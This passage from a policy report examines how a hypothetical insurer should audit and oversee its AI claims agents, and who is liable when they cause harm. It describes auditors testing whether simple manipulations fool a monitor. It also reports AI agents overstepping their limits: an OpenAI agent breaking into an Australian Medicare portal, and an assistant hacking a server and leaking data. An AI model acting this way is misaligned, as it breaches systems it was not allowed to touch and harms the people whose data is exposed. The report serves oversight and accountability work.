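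The preference for continuous access comes partly from banking and nuclear power. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every US nuclear plant. Permanent inspectors learn how a bank or plant works and can see whether a fix lasts.

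Outside assessors may grow too friendly with the people they inspect. Nuclear regulators rotate their inspectors, and certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they have examined. If there are too few qualified assessors to rotate, colleagues who work elsewhere can review their findings.

Other precedents show how to protect secrets. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its team works in a lockable room with read-only access to the bank's systems. Countries can refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets, which offers some precedent for OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff. But bank and nuclear inspectors have legal powers, while METR and Transluce depend on voluntary agreements with companies.

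A voluntary assessment can also create legal risks for the company. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report on what had gone wrong. A company that invites assessors may therefore produce evidence against itself, while a competitor that invites nobody has no such report. Charnock and colleagues discuss exit clauses that would let a company block publication of the findings. Such clauses might persuade more companies to take part, but would keep the worst findings from the public.

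### The audit duty in Illinois

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law. The developers must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks.

Auditing compliance is different from testing whether the safeguards work. A developer could follow its published framework exactly and pass the audit with a monitor that simple manipulations fool, unless the auditor's task includes attacking the monitor.

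The duty falls on developers of the most advanced models, so an insurer that only runs agents on such a model would not have to arrange an audit. The insurer also would not learn from an audit of the developer whether its own stewards are too busy or its own agents can still open expired policies.

### An audit plan for the insurer

The insurer needs a simpler test than one that takes six people four months, because its agents settle claims and most of what an auditor has to check is recorded at a bank or on a mail server. The plan below is a proposal, and its hours are estimates.

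| Test | Sample | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 300 payments and letters, drawn at random from the bank's and mail server's records | 15 |
| Accuracy | 100 new seeded tests, half of them bad payments and half wrongful refusals | 50 |
| Missed harm | 400 unflagged payments and refusals, checked against the original documents | 67 |
| Escalation | 30 past alerts, plus two test alerts at awkward times | 12 |
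| Stopping power | One unannounced stop of test agents in a copy of the claims system | 8 |
| Reported figures | One month of the dashboard, recalculated from the original records | 16 |

This comes to 168 hours, or about two weeks for two people. At €100 an hour, it would cost €16,800, roughly what the insurer would owe on two claims like the one it wrongly refused.

The insurer needs a small team that includes an accounting firm, a security tester and an experienced claims handler from outside the company. The accounting firm would know how to sample records, but perhaps not how to deceive a language model, which the security tester could do. The claims handler could judge whether it was fair to refuse a claim, which the security tester might not be able to do. The team should not include the vendor or any firm that helped design the controls or hopes to sell the repairs.

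The oversight board should hire the outside auditors and pay them from its own budget. Because they also examine the board's work, the auditors' full report should go to the directors at the same time as it goes to the board.

The insurer should commission the full audit every year. Its internal auditors, who do not report to the claims manager, can repeat the coverage and accuracy tests every three months with smaller samples. A new model version, a higher payment limit or a serious incident should lead to an extra test of whatever changed. The auditors should choose the dates of the seeded tests without telling the stewards or the validator's owner.

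**Coverage.** If 2% of payments and letters bypassed the validator, a random sample of 300 would have about a 0.2% chance (0.98³⁰⁰) of including none that did. If 1% bypassed it, the chance would be about 5%. Finding none in the sample is therefore good evidence that less than 1% bypass the validator. But that small share could still cause much of the harm, so the auditors should take a separate sample from new agents and recently connected tools.

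Suppose the dashboard shows a catch rate of 80%, but the validator flags only 60 of the auditors' 100 tests. The 95% interval runs from 50% to 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The validator's owner has probably been testing it on violations it already handles well. If the validator flags 40 harmful actions a day, the insurer should now estimate that there are 67 in total rather than 50, and that the validator misses about 27 a day rather than ten.

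Using this sample to estimate missed harm does not depend on anyone's skill at inventing violations. If the auditors find three harmful actions among the 400, the estimated rate is 0.75%, with an interval of about 0.3% to 2.2%. For 2,000 payments and refusals a day, that is 5 to 44 missed cases. The estimate is rough, but it would show that a dashboard figure of only one or two a day was too low.

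A firm with five agents could manage with much less. It might swap 50 seeded tests a year with a similar firm in another region, so that neither firm assesses its own oversight system.

The contract should let the auditors choose their own samples and speak to any steward without a manager present. It should also give them access to the vendor's records of tool calls and handoffs. If the vendor refuses, the auditors should state which records were missing and which conclusions they could not reach without them.

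The insurer may correct factual errors and remove policyholders' personal details. It may also withhold the description of a weakness for up to 60 days while staff fix it. The auditors then repeat the test that the system failed. After that, the insurer should publish a summary with the catch rates, the number of missed cases and its response to each recommendation. If the directors still leave a serious weakness unfixed, the contract should allow the auditors to give the full report to the insurance regulator.

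## Deciding who is liable when an agent causes harm

The insurer's auditors can find a weakness, but they cannot make anyone pay for the harm it caused. A court can, if there is a person or company to hold liable. Several parties could usually be held liable for harm an AI agent causes, because the developer, the vendor and the insurer each control part of what it does.

### Four routes to compensation

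The simplest option for a policyholder is to sue for breach of contract. The insurer's contract promises to pay for storm damage, so the insurer breaches it by wrongly refusing her €8,000 claim. She doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, or even that an AI agent was involved.

People who have no contract with the insurer usually have to rely on negligence. Suppose the insurer's agent wrongly reports a roofer for fraud and he loses customers. He has to prove that the insurer owed him a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused his loss.

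Agents make each of these harder to prove. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* gives the example of an AI personal assistant that has to sign its user up for a class at midnight. The server with her details is down, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's data. The company that built the model had never heard of the company that ran the server, so it is hard to argue that one owed the other a duty. Usually, though, only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable in law, and developers now know that agents sometimes break through obstacles. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as a sign that the safeguards were inadequate.

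Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The European Union's new rules apply to software but don't cover every kind of loss.

The last route to liability is responsibility for those who act on one's behalf. An employer generally pays for harm its employees cause in the course of their work, so the insurer is liable if a steward carelessly approves a harmful letter. This rule is harder to apply to the AI agent that drafted the letter.

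### Why software cannot be an agent in law

In English and American common law, agency is a relationship between two persons, who both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot give legal consent or be sued, and it has no assets to pay damages.

Agency law is still useful as an analogy. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses it to identify three problems that AI agents share with human agents. The agent may have information that its principal lacks, as when it opened the expired policy and the steward could not see the date. It has discretion, since "settle the claim" leaves many decisions to the agent. And it may not be loyal, for example if a vendor has tuned it to favour certain repair firms. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well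 on agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also advises against applying agency law directly, and instead treats it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet.

Courts may nevertheless borrow some of its concepts to decide whether a company authorised what its software did. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* describes three:

- *Actual authority* comes from instructions and settings, such as the payment limit in the insurer's register.
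- *Apparent authority* comes from what an outsider can reasonably believe. If an agent tells a flooded family that the insurer will pay for a hotel, the insurer may have to pay even though the register forbids such promises.
- *Ratification* happens when a company knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act, such as a settlement the agent had no permission to negotiate.

The review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that this approach relies heavily on the common law and leaves out other legal systems. A German court, for example, would start from the civil code.

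### Blaming the AI in court

An early decision shows that a company gains little by blaming its software. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. A page linked from the answer said the airline did not accept applications after travel, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

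In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity", and replied that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. The Business Times, like many accounts, attributes the "separate legal entity" phrase to the airline itself.

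Air Canada also lost on two points because it brought no evidence. It claimed that its terms barred the refund but did not submit those terms, and it offered no figure for the reduced fare, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. An insurer that cannot produce its agents' records could lose in the same way.

The ruling comes from a small claims tribunal, so other courts do not have to follow it, and the chatbot only gave information. The AI search summaries in a German case from June 2026 also only gave information. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court held Google liable for the summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the facts themselves. By that reasoning, the insurer could not excuse a wrong refusal by saying the policyholder should have reread her policy.

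A case closer to agents involves Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. According to Mondaq, a US federal court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of those employers. The legal agent would be Workday itself, a company with assets. The court has not decided that Workday discriminated against anyone, but a vendor whose product takes over a decision can no longer assume that only its customers will face claims. Mondaq describes the wider question of liability for AI agents as unsettled in the United States.

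In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46. The bill became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow, and the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. In California, the insurer could not argue in its defence that its agent chose the expired policy by itself, but it could show that the vendor's search tool ignored dates.

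### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, mainly those used in sensitive fields such as hiring and credit or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the "provider". For the insurer's agents, that would normally be the vendor.

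| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | People can understand the system's limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, give oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

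The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in June 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The insurer's roof agents probably fall outside these duties. The high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not settling property claims. A court might still use Articles 14 and 26 as a guide to what a careful insurer would do. If the insurer used the same agents to price health insurance, they would become high-risk, and the insurer could take on the provider's duties because it had changed their purpose.

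*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act fits agents badly because it assumes that a system has a stable purpose and that its risks are mostly known before it goes on sale. The paper cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would help a little by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough.

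A stronger objection, from Gardhouse and colleagues, is that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and stop it safely, which may be impossible once an agent has done something irreversible. One answer is that Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". The insurer could comply by holding large payments for approval, without anyone following all 100,000 actions. That answer is weaker when the harm comes from many small actions that each look safe.

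They also argue that deployers have no clear duty to carry out the oversight measures that providers design. This seems overstated, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, which must describe those measures. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing" the measures. The duty is, however, vague about how much oversight is enough.

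The Act has two other gaps that are hard to dispute. Companies that supply only a tool, such as the weather service the insurer's agents consult, are neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act mostly leaves their obligations to contracts. The Act also gives individuals no right to sue for a breach, so a policyholder can complain to a regulator but must seek compensation under another law.

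Singapore has chosen guidance instead of binding rules. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government statement of 22 January, asks organisations to limit agents' powers in advance, define when a person must approve an action, test and control agents throughout their use, and inform and train users. An update in May added advice on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company that ignores the framework could therefore still lose a negligence case.

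### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives individuals a claim. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It also keeps manufacturers liable for defects that arise later through updates under their control.

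The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. This can be very hard with complex software, so the directive helps the claimant in two ways.

A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

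Second, the court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but it would need good logs to do so.

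The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Only individuals can claim compensation under it. Suppose the insurer's customers have an app whose agent shuts off the water when a sensor detects a leak. If a defect makes the agent open the valve and flood a kitchen, the homeowner could claim against the manufacturer. She could not use the directive if her insurance claim were wrongly refused, because it does not cover purely financial losses. The insurer could not use it either if an agent paid the wrong person.

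A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove in other claims involving AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Most disputes over the insurer's agents would therefore depend on contracts and national law.

### The Medicare portal

None of these routes helps people who don't know that an agent has harmed them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during an internal run. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that operates the portal, did not notice.

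The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November. The dates are in Australian time, which is why some reports place the breach on 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past agent runs |
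| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness, informs the national signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers receive a briefing |
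| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

Services Australia received no warning of the breach for 83 days, though OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 of them. The government then took nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticising OpenAI's delay, but he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

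OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called OpenAI's response to the breach "not good enough" and said the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He accepted that it should have shared even partial information sooner, and that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so contacted technical staff instead of ministers. OpenAI says it now notifies affected parties before it fully understands an incident. It told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

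The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI had built the model and was running the agent itself, so there was no vendor or customer to blame. But if the damage had been serious, a similar delay could have left the victims unable to limit their losses. The Australian government is considering making companies report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome that requirement.

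The insurer should apply the same lesson to its own mistakes. If an agent emails medical details to a stranger, the insurer should tell the policyholder as soon as it knows, even if it can't yet explain the cause.

### One wrong payment, three sets of facts

Suppose a fire damages a policyholder's house and an AI agent sends her €50,000 settlement to a stranger, who empties the account and disappears. The insurer still owes her €50,000 under her policy, so it pays again. It then has to find out who bears the loss of the first payment.

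Under its contract, the vendor pays for losses from faults in its software, up to €30,000. The insurer has also bought cover from an outside underwriter for its own technical and staff errors. Under this policy, the insurer bears the first €5,000 of any loss. The policy applies only if the insurer uses the controls it declared, which include having a person approve every payment above €10,000.

**A model defect.** The vendor has installed a new model version that sometimes swaps the account numbers of customers with the same surname. A steward approved the payment, but the vendor's screen showed the right name and no sign of the swap. The insurer reruns 500 old claims and finds four swaps with the new version and none with the old one. With this evidence, the vendor pays up to its limit and the underwriter covers most of the rest.

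The vendor may want to recover its €30,000 from the model's developer, but Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Under such a term, the vendor could have to bear the whole €30,000. The insurer could try suing the developer for negligence, but many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

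**Excessive permissions.** During a storm, the insurer let agents pay up to €100,000 without approval, and nobody lowered the limit afterwards. An agent then misread an account number. The vendor had disclosed how often this error occurs and advised requiring approval for large payments. The log records who raised the limit and when. The vendor owes nothing because the software worked as described, and the underwriter refuses to pay because the insurer had switched off the approval control it declared.

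A steward ignored the validator's warning that the account had changed that morning and approved the payment after six seconds. The insurer is responsible for the steward's carelessness because the steward is its employee. The underwriter pays because a person approved the payment and it covers losses from staff carelessness.

| | Model defect | Excessive permissions | Ignored alert |
|---|---|---|---|
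| Decisive record | Model versions and the repeated test | History of permission changes | When the alert appeared and when the steward approved |
| Vendor pays | €30,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Underwriter pays | €15,000 | €0 | €45,000 |
| Insurer pays | €5,000 | €50,000 | €5,000 |

One more log entry can change these results. In the third case, an entry showing that the vendor's dashboard never displayed the alert would make the failure a software fault, and the vendor would owe €30,000. If nobody recorded what the screen displayed, the insurer will struggle to prove its claim against the vendor. But if the contract required the vendor to keep that record, a court may hold the gap against the vendor, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's missing evidence. The log also has to be tamper-evident. In the second case, for example, the insurer could save €45,000 by forging a record that a person had approved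 the payment.

More than one party can be at fault. Suppose the new model version swapped the account numbers and the steward also ignored a clear alert. If a court held the vendor and the insurer equally responsible, the vendor would pay €25,000, the underwriter €20,000 and the insurer €5,000.

These contracts only move the cost among the companies that sign them. The policyholder did not agree to the vendor's €30,000 limit, so the limit cannot reduce what the insurer owes her. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for most of its mistakes. The underwriter's condition counteracts this by making the insurer bear the whole loss when it drops a control.

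### Strict liability or fault

Under a fault rule, the victim has to show that a company was careless. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was. The choice matters because even with validators and attentive stewards, the insurer's agents would still complete about 21 harmful actions a day. Policyholders can rely on their contracts, but a roofer whom an agent wrongly accuses of fraud might get nothing under a fault rule if the insurer had taken reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework when reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

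The economist Steven Shavell gave a further argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care does not pay for the harm it still causes, so it may do too much of the risky activity. If the insurer had to compensate everyone its agents wrongly accused, it might decide that they should not report fraud at all. Under strict liability, the victim would also not need an expert to explain what reasonable care means for a new technology.

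The main argument for fault-based liability is that it rewards precautions directly, because a company that tests its agents and staffs its review properly has a defence. Strict liability could also discourage useful agents, especially at small firms that cannot buy insurance, and could make a company pay for harm that another company was better placed to prevent. But a fault rule gives companies a reason to keep poor records, since a detailed log may prove their own carelessness. Disclosure orders and presumptions like those in the Product Liability Directive reduce that incentive.

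Even under strict liability, the victim has to show that the agent caused the harm, and lawmakers have to decide which company pays first. It would be unfair to make the developer pay for everything when a deployer has removed a payment limit, but if only the deployer paid, a developer could ignore a defect that affects thousands of customers.

Combining strict liability with fault-based liability seems best. The deployer should be strictly liable to outsiders, because it chose to use agents, profits from them and is the company a victim can most easily identify. It should be able to recover its losses from the vendor or developer according to their share of the fault, using the records each had a duty to keep. The roofer could then claim compensation without working out whether the model, the permissions or a steward caused the false report, and the companies would still have a reason to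 investigate.
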